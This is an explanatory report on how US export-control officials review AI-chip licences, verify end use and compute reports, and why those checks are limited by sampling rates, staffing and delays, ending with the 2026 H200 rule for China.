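# How export-licensing and compute-reporting bodies check what AI companies tell them

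## How licences and compute reports are checked, and what a check can prove

Export controls are government rules on which goods may go to which buyers abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses and enforces the rules. Since October 2022 those goods have included the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addresses public comments on the chip rules. Some governments also want AI developers to report how much computation they use to train a large model.

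Export licensing and compute reporting both rely on documents that the companies write themselves. An official in Washington who reviews a licence application has mostly the seller's description of the chips and the buyer's description of how it will use them. The chips are abroad or soon will be. The official's ability to detect a false account depends on what other evidence is available and how often someone goes to check. Whether a company tells the truth depends on how likely it is to be caught lying and what it would lose if it were.

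### One licence, from application to delivery

A hypothetical server builder in California has an order for 4,000 AI chips from a data-centre company in a country for which chips of that power need a licence. The builder must identify the chips' Export Control Classification Number, which US rules use to sort controlled goods, and may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for the number if it is unsure. A central figure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. For computers bound for a group of countries that the US restricts on national-security grounds, the applicant must also submit technical specifications and product brochures to corroborate its data, according to the copy of the regulation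 on CustomsMobile.

The application lists the parties, the quantities and the intended use. A purchase order and an end-use statement support it. The end-use statement is the buyer's signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads a licence application first. Its regulations require its officers to examine the item and its end use, consider how reliable each party is and review any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the procedure as of April 2025. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which BIS describes in *Operating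 Committee (OC)*. Its chair weighs the recommendations, may hear the applicant in person, and decides on average within 14 days of the deadline for the departments' views. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee. Under BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*, BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it.

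Much of the review consists of checking names. BIS officers screen applications against internal watch lists, and for some foreign parties they write a Bona Fides Information Report, which assesses how risky the party is. The other departments do not always see these reports. GAO learned that BIS kept them on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy could access, and that Energy officials sometimes did not know a report existed. Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure, in which BIS shares more of what it knows.

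BIS can also carry out an end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer either before shipment (a pre-license check) or after it (a post-shipment verification).

Suppose BIS approves the 4,000 chips. The builder or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number as proof. The carrier issues a waybill, and the receiving warehouse logs what arrives. Months later, a US official may visit to check for diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user, place or purpose that the licence does not allow.

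The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes such visits step by step, though it covers the controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, not AI chips. A specialist picks a shipment from trade and licensing records and asks the exporter for the licence, the export filing, the waybill or invoice and a description of the product. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits the site, tries to account for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer complies, and "unfavorable" that there are signs it does not. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the visit, because the buyer refused to cooperate or because the officer could not find the business or establish what had happened to the goods. BIS checks less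 than 1% of exported items a year in this way, so an officer will most likely never check the 4,000 chips.

A developer that files a compute report, unlike a company applying for an export licence, does not need approval. It tells an agency how much compute it used to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and carries on working. There is no shipment for customs officers to stop. The agency also has less to check the report against. When chips are shipped, the seller, carrier and buyer each keep records. A training run takes place in the company's own data centre or on machines it rents, and the evidence consists of job logs, bills and power readings held by the company or its cloud provider.

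In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a way to use those records if the US ever limits how much computing a cloud provider may sell to certain customers. The provider would add up each customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours of chip time it billed, and report twice a year with its billing records attached. Because a customer could still spread its work over several providers so that none saw the whole, they want providers to share information, roughly as banks do against fraud.

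### Product, buyer, location, use

An official reviewing a file may want to know any of four things: whether the product is the one described, whether the buyer is who it claims to be, where the chips are now, and what the buyer does with them. Avellar and Grunewald sort their ten verification methods by location, user and use. Product should be a fourth category, since a licence for one chip does not cover a more powerful one.

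Documents are most useful for checking the product. A reviewer can use the manufacturer's data sheet to calculate the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and see whether the applicant has classified it correctly. But this only checks the model named on the form. To confirm that the crate contains that model, someone has to open it and perhaps switch the chip on.

The seller is the first to check who the buyer is, through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which it establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The law encourages this check through the knowledge standard, which makes an exporter liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of a prohibited user or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* advises exporters to begin by deciding whether a deal has "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's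 needs. A red flag creates a duty to ask. A firm also may not deliberately avoid learning about a problem, for instance by having its sales staff discourage customers from talking about the end use. The Bureau has since issued further red flags for advanced chips, in response to diversion schemes it had identified.

Documents can help establish who a buyer is if they come from someone other than the buyer. Company registers show directors and sometimes owners. Screening software compares these names with the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, and with several other lists. The software depends on the quality of its data, and a careful buyer can put enough companies between itself and the order to keep its name out of that data. These checks also happen before the sale, and many of the chips pass through distributors and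 resellers. Under the current rules, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, the chip designer and the server builder are not liable for a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods. The foreign reseller is legally liable, but bringing it to court may require an extradition.

A receiving log is evidence that a chip arrived, but it doesn't show where the chip is now. BIS's own records show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a buyer over time, not how many are in the building. The general record-keeping rule does not require buyers to keep inventory logs, though BIS does require them from data centres that hold a special advance approval. Checking a chip's current location requires reading serial numbers on site, watching a video feed, having a chip sent in, or timing a signal to it and back.

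Use is the hardest of the four to establish. A checker can compare the declared purpose with the buyer's line of business and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory needs so much computing. A front company with a plausible business will pass that comparison, so Avellar and Grunewald give the method a low rating. They add that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing, so a search for unusually large customers can miss them. Only the machines' operating records might show what a buyer actually runs.

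### Comparing the papers with each other

Checkers compare several documents because any single one is weak evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe how to do this for a random sample of chips. The checker may be BIS, the exporter's own compliance staff or an outside auditor.

The checker first compares the licence with the electronic export filing, the purchase order, the commercial invoice and the end-use statement. The parties, quantities and destinations should all match. The checker then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving reports and inventory logs at the licensed address. If the licence and invoice are for 4,000 chips but the waybill and receiving log are for 3,600, either 400 chips went somewhere else or someone made a mistake, and the checker has reason to question the exporter. BIS has the legal authority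 to do all of this, but the two researchers could not establish how systematically it does so.

They rate the method "low" for effectiveness, the lowest of three grades. They define a low-rated method as one that can flag problems but that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat. They rate on-site inspections "high". They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them in the field.

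The reasons for the grade are still clear. People forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. Tracing every chip through resellers would require access to company records in many countries, so the proposed check would cover only direct sales by US firms and their foreign subsidiaries. That leaves out resales, where much of the risk lies. A cross-check can also find only contradictions, so a false account will pass if all its numbers agree.

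A smuggler may not need to forge anything. It can take delivery of 4,000 chips at the licensed address, let the warehouse sign for them, and truck them out a month later, and every document in the file will be genuine. Checking documents is still more useful than its grade suggests against an exporter that is careless or lies clumsily, because carriers and customs officials hold copies that the exporter cannot change. It also gives the government a list of where each chip should be, by serial number, and an inspector can do little without that list.

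### How many serial numbers to read

An inspector at a site with 20,000 chips can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 5% of the chips are missing. Each serial number drawn at random from the list then has a 95% chance of belonging to a chip that is present. The chance that 59 draws all belong to chips that are present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

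At a large site, the number of chips an inspector needs to sample depends mainly on the share missing and hardly at all on the site's size. For the same chance of detection, the inspector needs to sample 29 chips if 10% are missing, but 299 if 1% are missing. If someone removes 100 of the 20,000 chips (0.5%), there is about a three-in-four chance that the removal will go undetected in a sample of 59. The rule is therefore good at detecting large-scale diversion but poor at detecting small diversions.

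Sampling also works only if the list is reliable and the chips on show are genuine. If the site's operator wrote the list and left out the chips it had sold on, the inspector will find every serial number drawn from it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips those are. Fakes can also defeat the check, and in a 2026 indictment US prosecutors allege that smugglers put up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Suppose that a fake stands in for each missing chip and the inspector recognises only half of the fakes. The 5% gap is then as hard to detect as a 2.5% gap, and the sample has to double, to 119. If the inspector recognises none, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald mention one remedy, which is to power up a chip and have it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic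 key, but this is slower than reading a sticker.

### When cheating stops paying

Most shipments will never have an inspector, so a great deal depends on whether the possibility of one keeps companies honest. Let g be the gain from a violation, p the chance of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection finds the violation, and F the fine, which comes on top of losing the gain. The cheat ends up paying F with probability p × d and otherwise keeps g. On average, cheating does not pay if

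p × d × (F + g) > g

Suppose a violation would gain a company $1 million and an inspection has an 80% chance of finding it (d = 0.8). If BIS inspects 1% of shipments, the fine must exceed $124 million to deter the violation. If it inspects 10%, the fine must exceed $11.5 million. The required fine rises in proportion to the gain, so at the 1% rate a gain of $100 million would require a fine of more than $12.4 billion.

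The formula also lets us compare paper checks with site visits. If BIS compared the documents for every shipment but caught only one diversion in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $19 million for each million gained to deter diversion. Those checks would be a weaker deterrent than visiting one site in ten with inspectors who know what they are looking for. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, since nobody has measured d for either method.

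The same condition appears in the literature on inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field and treats the inspector's problem as an extension of statistical testing in which the party under inspection also chooses how to behave. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that a state under a disarmament treaty will obey if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + gain/sanction). If the sanction is 124 times the gain, as in the chip example, this threshold is 99.2%.

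This assumes that the cheat knows the odds, cares only about the average result and can pay. A reseller with a rented office and no assets could not pay a $124 million fine. The threat of prison, or of permanently losing their chip supply, probably deters such people more than the fine does.

Predictable inspections also weaken the deterrent. In Avenhaus's analysis of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, the right inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine. The real figures roughly satisfied that formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. BIS's practice of notifying the foreign government or the company before a visit gives a diverter a similar chance to avoid detection.

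An inspector can benefit from announcing its testing policy, as opposed to the date of an inspection. In Avenhaus's basic model, an inspectee will cheat some of the time when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. If the inspector instead commits publicly to how sensitive its tests will be, and the inspectee believes it, the inspector can choose a level of sensitivity at which the inspectee obeys the rules. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

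Where inspectors go matters as much as how many there are. Avenhaus reports from the arms-control work that inspectors should put more effort where a violation would be more profitable, because violations are concentrated there too. For BIS, that would mean using its few visits to check large orders of the most powerful chips. Agencies can also choose which companies to inspect based on their record of compliance. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, used this kind of targeting to explain why many firms comply with pollution rules although inspections are rare and fines are small.

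Cason and Gangadharan (2006) give numerical values for his model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. In each period, it inspects a firm in the lenient group with 20% probability and fines violators 50. In the strict group, the probability is 50% and the fine is 300. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. If an inspector finds a firm in the strict group in compliance, the firm has a 90% chance of moving back.

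Complying costs 200 a period. The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would cheat even there. But complying can also get the firm moved back to the lenient group. If there is a 90% chance after each period of another one, the model's formulas give expected total costs of about 877 for a firm in the strict group that complies until it is released and then cheats whenever it is in the lenient group, compared with 1,500 for a firm that never complies.

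In the long run, the first firm is in the strict group, and complying, about 31% of the time, and inspectors visit it in about 29% of periods across both groups. If the same inspections were spread evenly, at a flat rate of 29% and with the higher fine of 300 every time, the expected penalty would be 88. Complying costs 200, so nobody would comply. Targeting therefore gets some compliance from the same number of inspections, though the firm still cheats more than two-thirds of the time.

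People respond to the scheme less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan tested it on 114 students at Purdue University. With the numbers above, the theory predicts that all of them would comply when in the strict group and none when in the lenient group. The actual compliance rates were 63% and 11%. They also cite field studies of American paper mills and Canadian petroleum storage sites that fit the model. In the Canadian study, inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

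There are also theoretical doubts. Raymond (1999) shows that the result need not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs, which is the normal situation. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, explain the same puzzle differently, suggesting that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere.

BIS already has the parts of a Harrington scheme. After an unfavorable or unverified visit, its staff are supposed to put the parties on an internal Watch List, which brings closer screening of their later applications, and they can nominate unverified parties for a public Unverified List. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that staff sometimes did so late or not at all. The model also doesn't account for the fact that a chip reseller, unlike a paper mill, can escape its record by closing one company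 and registering another. The new company starts in the lenient group unless someone's KYC check connects the two.

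## The US export-control bureau: staff, licence reviews and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to connect new shell companies with old offenders. On 30 September 2024, the end of the US government's fiscal year, it had funding for 585 positions and had filled 533 of them. Those staff reviewed tens of thousands of licence applications a year, wrote the rules, investigated violations and visited buyers abroad.

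### Where the staff and money went

BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and gained 182 more by fiscal 2024, according to GAO. Of those, 104 went to a new office that keeps foreign adversaries' technology out of American communications networks, which is a separate job from export control. Export Enforcement, which investigates violations and checks foreign buyers, grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, which reviews licence applications and writes the rules, grew from 217 to 218.

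BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, up from 24,782 in 2013. If Export Administration, which handles licensing, was about as large in 2023 as in 2024, applications per position rose from 114 to 174. The number per licensing officer was higher, since some of those positions belong to rule-writers and managers.

BIS could not show GAO how many people it needed. It last made a bureau-wide plan in 2016, for fiscal 2018 to 2022, and its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after fiscal 2017. Officials could not confirm whether anyone had used it later, because the employees who had worked on it had left. In 2024 BIS wrote a new assessment and told GAO that it was based on a staffing model, but did not provide the model. BIS counts the licences it processes and the checks it makes, but not the hours they take, so it cannot calculate how many staff a growing workload requires.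 Officials said that volatile funding discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget. In June 2025 the Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation of a long-term plan. In December it told GAO that it would not respond further to any of the report's four recommendations, and GAO lists all four as open.

BIS's headcount has fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to Office of Personnel Management figures cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. That fits GAO's count, since 101 is 19% of 533. The reporters also checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website, interviewed people who knew of the changes, and concluded that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most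 senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with BIS's operations told them that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter that the Department of Commerce had lost a similar share of its staff, roughly 20% (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She blamed that loss for delays at BIS, but the figure covers the whole department, of which BIS is a small part. It came from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), a study of staffing at 11 agencies and 12 of their subcomponents. Warren asked BIS how many of its own employees had left.

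New money has gone mostly to enforcement. In 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House subcommittee that the administration wanted $303 million for fiscal 2026. Axios reported that the request would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents and raise the number of export control officers, who inspect buyers abroad, from 12 to 30. Another $6 million was for engineers and technical experts. Congress enacted $235 million, 23% more than the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

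For fiscal 2027 BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the request includes 290 special agents, 57 enforcement analysts and an increase in export control officers from 25 to more than 65. It also includes 38 engineers, who would serve as expert witnesses in prosecutions, but does not mention the licence backlog. Kessler gave licensing more attention in his July 2026 testimony. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, Export Administration would also hire engineers and technical experts to assess complex technologies. An engineer in the licensing unit can question a chip's stated performance before BIS approves the sale, whereas an expert witness usually becomes involved after the goods have shipped.

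### How long a licence takes

Officials, senators and exporters quote very different licence waiting times, partly because they are averaging different things. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives its figures for the last two years in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The longest waits come from a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

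| Time | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days on average | Fiscal 2023 | All applications BIS processed | BIS figure, in CSIS |
| 60 days on average | Calendar 2024 | All applications BIS processed | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 62 days on average | Calendar 2025 | All applications BIS processed, about 30,500 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 76 days on average | First half of 2025 | Chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, from data supplied by members of the Semiconductor Industry Association | Transport Topics |
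| Over 180 days on average, for 56% of firms | Survey of January to March 2026 | 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in semiconductors | CSIS |

In her letter, Warren compares BIS's average of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023 and calls the change a stark increase under Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Her numbers are right, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before either man took office, so only two of the 24 extra days came in 2025.

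Licensing delays could have grown in 2025 without raising BIS's average processing time, because the average leaves out applications that are still waiting for a decision. If BIS decides 90 applications in 40 days each and leaves ten others waiting for 300 days, it will report an average of 40 days, although the average wait so far across all 100 is 66. BIS points out that its 62-day average is well under the 90-day limit, but some applications can be far beyond that limit even when the average is low. Companies in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) reported applications pending for one to two years. Most of them (56%) said that comparable applications used to take one to three months.

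BIS is also processing fewer applications. It processed about 30,500 in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. Two people who had seen the data told Bloomberg that the number processed fell by roughly 25% in 2025, while the person familiar with BIS's operations said that companies had submitted 15% fewer applications than in 2024. If both are right, the number processed fell faster than the number submitted. Warren has asked BIS how many applications it received and how many it processed, which would show how fast the backlog is growing.

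### Why reviews slowed

Staff losses may explain part of the slowdown in licence reviews, but the departures that Bloomberg counted came after the average review time had reached 60 days. Some of the earlier slowdown may have occurred because the number of licensing staff stayed the same for a decade while applications rose by half, though the workload was already high in 2023, when reviews still averaged 38 days. The later loss of 15 or more licensing officers probably added to the delays.

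Several of Bloomberg's sources blame the delays on Kessler's own review of applications. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, many of them routine, and his predecessors rarely looked at individual cases. The sources say that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, that a computer system now lets him block any of them, and that Lutnick often demands the final word too. Another source and photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures indicate that BIS suspended all licence processing for months in early 2025. Kessler reportedly told staff in February 2026 that there had been no pause. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the accounts of that meeting and of Lutnick's role false, and said that tighter control by the administration had not caused a backlog. This person attributed the fall in processed licences partly to the 43-day government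 shutdown and the drop in applications. But the shutdown came in the last quarter of 2025, so it cannot explain the 76-day average that chip companies measured in the first half of that year, and fewer applications should have shortened the queue.

The administration publicly defends itself by saying that it now examines applications that its predecessor waved through. BIS says in its annual report that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Spread evenly over four years, 2,100 licences would be about 390 every nine months. But stricter reviews need not take longer, since BIS can refuse an application quickly. The cases may also be harder. CSIS acknowledges that applications for China can raise more complex security questions, and firms that named China as a primary market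 reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. Only seven firms were in the second group, and their median was still well over the 90-day limit.

Exporters told CSIS that BIS took a long time to assign licensing officers to applications, which suggests it has too few, and that it lacked staff who understood semiconductors. They also said that applications for China seemed to sit at the final approval stage until BIS's leaders gave guidance, which suggests that those delays came from undecided questions higher up. It seems likely that waiting for leaders explains many of the longest delays and that short staffing explains some of the rest, but testing this would require times for each stage, which BIS doesn't publish.

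Exporters can lose sales because of the delay. Of the firms that told CSIS the value of their held-up exports, 76% put it above $10 million. The highest figure was $600 million, excluding a claim of $6.5 billion that CSIS treats as an outlier. More than half (54%) said they had lost business, and 42% said they had paid to hold stock. These firms have an interest in the issue, and nobody has verified their answers. CSIS also distributed the survey through three industry associations, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to respond.

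Slow reviews also make personal access more valuable. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood. Bloomberg's sources say that when companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to call him to have a licence approved. A large chipmaker can do that more easily than a small exporter, and the Defense Department's reviewers do not take part in the call. Fast reviews carry risks too, which researchers have measured among patent and medicine examiners working to deadlines.

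### Conditions that BIS removed

The other departments can recommend conditions on a licence instead of refusing it. Reviewers often do so for technology bound for China or for countries that make aerospace parts for it. A condition may persuade a sceptical department to accept the sale.

Defense officials gave GAO seven licences and said BIS had removed one or more conditions from each after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The end users were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not consulted the departments that wanted the conditions. Defense learned of the removals by accident, when its reviewers looked up old licences as precedents for new applications.

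BIS acknowledged removing conditions in five of the seven cases and said it had imposed conditions in the other two. It cited its own 2014 memorandum, which told reviewers not to restate rules that apply to every licence. BIS said that in three of these five cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and that in the remaining two they concerned goods or uses outside the transaction. Defense replied that the memorandum was outdated and did not allow BIS to act alone, and said BIS's leaders had agreed that BIS could not act alone under it.

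BIS may be right that those conditions added nothing, but it decided this alone after a committee had settled the matter, so the other departments could not rely on agreements they had reached. BIS told GAO that since 2023 it has sent such disagreements to the dispute procedure instead. GAO pointed out that this would not obviously fix the problem, because the seven licences had already been through that procedure.

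### Checks in China and Hong Kong

Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved a sale, end-use checks are its main way to find out whether the buyer told the truth. BIS reports that it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, about one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar 2025, so BIS decides nearly all applications without anyone having visited the buyer for that application. Export control officers abroad carried out 88% of the checks, or about 135 each if there were 12 officers, as Kessler said that year.

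The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024. American companies sent 9,349,553 exports there in those years, so BIS selected about one in 14,600 for a check. It selected 62 in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The auditors looked at whether staff had carried out the checks, recorded the results on time and acted on them, but did not judge how BIS chose which exports to check.

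The auditors found 99 end-use checks still open in BIS's case system. For 23 of these, covering goods worth $1.75 million, nobody had made the visit. BIS had the auditors black out what the goods were. For most of the other 76, the visit had taken place, but specialists had not rated the check and sent it to a supervisor within the required time, which is ten days for a favourable result and five for an unfavourable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more.

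Because of these delays, specialists had not opened preliminary investigations in five cases where they should have, and had left Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off the internal Watch List in 13 cases. BIS listed the parties or opened investigations after the auditors raised the cases. It also set internal alerts on the buyers involved in the 23 missed visits.

BIS's managers did not know about any of this before the audit. The case system cannot alert supervisors to overdue checks, so they have to open the files one at a time to find them. BIS does not plan to add alerts to the current system, which it intends to replace as part of a wider overhaul.

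BIS accepted both recommendations. It will set up controls to track each check from approval to closure, and supervisors will report regularly to the head of enforcement. But it disputed the auditors' overall finding that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce the controls on China, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That objection has some merit. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024, and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. However, a settlement with the chip-design software firm Cadence accounts for $95 million of the penalties. Penalties also reflect past investigations more than current enforcement, since an export case generally takes four to five years from opening to closure, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General. BIS blamed the failings on the previous administration,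 although the audited period began in October 2019, during Trump's first term.

### Checks for goods diverted to Russia

The other audit, from May 2026, examined in more detail how BIS picks its targets. BIS refuses licences for most sensitive goods bound for Russia and Belarus, so its specialists look for shipments to other countries that might be sent on to those two. Officers carried out 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

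The auditors interviewed the eight export compliance specialists who choose which shipments to check. BIS issues written priorities for choosing them, but most of the specialists did not know about these or did not use them. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Some looked into the history of the companies involved, and others did not mention doing so consistently. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen a shipment, so nobody can check later whether they missed a more suspicious one.

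The specialists search by hand through millions of shipping records, using filters and spreadsheets. BIS built its case system to track investigations, and it cannot merge data from different sources or flag risky shipments. Some new specialists lack clearance to search certain export databases, so experienced colleagues send them extracts. The Inspector General reported similar problems in 2020. BIS responded by writing guides, but these explained how to enter data, not how to choose a target.

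Record-keeping was also poor. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. These proportions do not describe BIS's checks in general, because the auditors reviewed every unfavourable and unverified check but only 25 favourable ones, which they chose by judgement rather than at random. If anything, this makes the gaps more worrying, because most of the checks reviewed were cases in which BIS might need the evidence later.

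BIS often failed to act on bad results. It had opened no investigation for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to a Watch List entry, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One entry took 706 days. BIS attributed the late entries to the workload at the height of the new sanctions. One company did not answer the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

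### How rare an inspection is

BIS objected to the May auditors' measuring its work by the share of all exported items it checks. It said that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, don't merit a security check. The objection applies equally to the one-in-14,600 figure for China, which counts all exports whether or not they need a licence. Nobody has published the share of risky shipments, or of AI chips, that BIS checks in person.

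In fiscal 2025 BIS made 1,786 post-shipment verifications worldwide, about one for every 17 licence applications it processed in calendar 2025. That ratio probably overstates how often goods are checked, because one licence can cover many shipments and some checks concern goods that needed no licence. The rate depends heavily on the denominator, and the true rate for sensitive goods could be almost anywhere between one in 17 and a far lower figure. If visits catch four violations in five, the fine needed for deterrence ranges from about 20 times the gain at the higher rate to about 18,000 times at the lower one.

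BIS also cited the fact that almost 20% of its Russia-related checks had ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating as proof that the checks work. The checks did find suspicious buyers, but 94 of those 132 ratings were unverified, which does not establish a violation. Because specialists chose shipments they already suspected, the 20% figure does not measure how common diversion is among all buyers or show whether the specialists chose well. A favourable rating also does not prove that the goods stayed where the officer saw them.

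The auditors made six recommendations in May, and BIS accepted four: a written method for choosing targets and keeping records, training, a systematic way to flag risky shipments, and controls to ensure that staff follow up on bad results. It rejected a recommendation to study what automated tools would cost, because it was already working towards these tools as funding allowed. The Inspector General considered that response sufficient.

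BIS also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it ought to check. During the period audited, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, and two US-based agents who travelled to other countries. BIS said it refused because its priorities change, officers cannot always get access, and an arbitrary number would push them to hurry through visits. The worry about quotas is reasonable, but the Inspector General had recommended an assessment, and BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks in its performance plan. The Inspector General has asked BIS to reconsider.

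Figures on end-use checks would be of limited use on their own if specialists kept choosing every target by suspicion. BIS could select a small share of its checks at random from licensed shipments of the most sensitive goods. This would leave fewer visits for buyers it already distrusts, but it would let BIS estimate how often buyers whose paperwork raised no concerns have sent the goods elsewhere.

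## Sales of H200 chips to China: exporter certificates and laboratory tests

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an AI chip then banned for export to China, to approved Chinese customers. BIS had been reviewing licence applications for such sales under a presumption of denial, so exporters had little chance of approval. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption with case-by-case review. In return, the exporter must certify a long list of facts about its own supplies, its customer and its customer's customers.

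The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a qualifying chip to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

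The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai still face a presumption of denial, as do chips bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

### What the exporter vouches for

The exporter can file its certificates with the application or promise to file them before the chips leave, so BIS can approve a sale before it has seen them. BIS has promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected about 100 extra applications a year and put the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are usually formulaic, but this one is low for paperwork that includes an account of the world's chip-making capacity.

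| What the exporter certifies or supplies | Who holds the evidence | What BIS can check from the application alone | How a false statement could come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance | Manufacturer | Whether the figures match the public data sheet | Laboratory test before export |
| Exports to China and Macau of at most 50% of US shipments | Exporter | The arithmetic, but not the sales figures | Audit of invoices and deliveries |
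| No delay to US customers' orders | Exporter and its US customers | Almost nothing | Complaint from a customer |
| No factory capacity diverted from US customers | Exporter and chip factory | Almost nothing | Inspection of the factory's order book |
| No military or other barred user | Buyer | Names, against US lists | Intelligence or a site visit |
| The buyer's customer screening and physical security | Buyer | Whether the plan is adequate on paper | Site visit |
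| Remote users from China, Macau and six other countries | Buyer, if it rents out computing | The names listed, but not any left out | The buyer's access logs |

To apply the 50% cap, BIS compares the total TPP of a model's chips sent to China and Macau with the TPP shipped for use in the United States since the model's launch. This looks like the easiest condition to enforce, but the size of the cap depends on how many chips stayed in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and that 85% of them stayed in the country, which gives a cap of 850,000 chips. Chris McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* counts all two million as American sales and arrives at a cap of about a million, or about 150,000 more.

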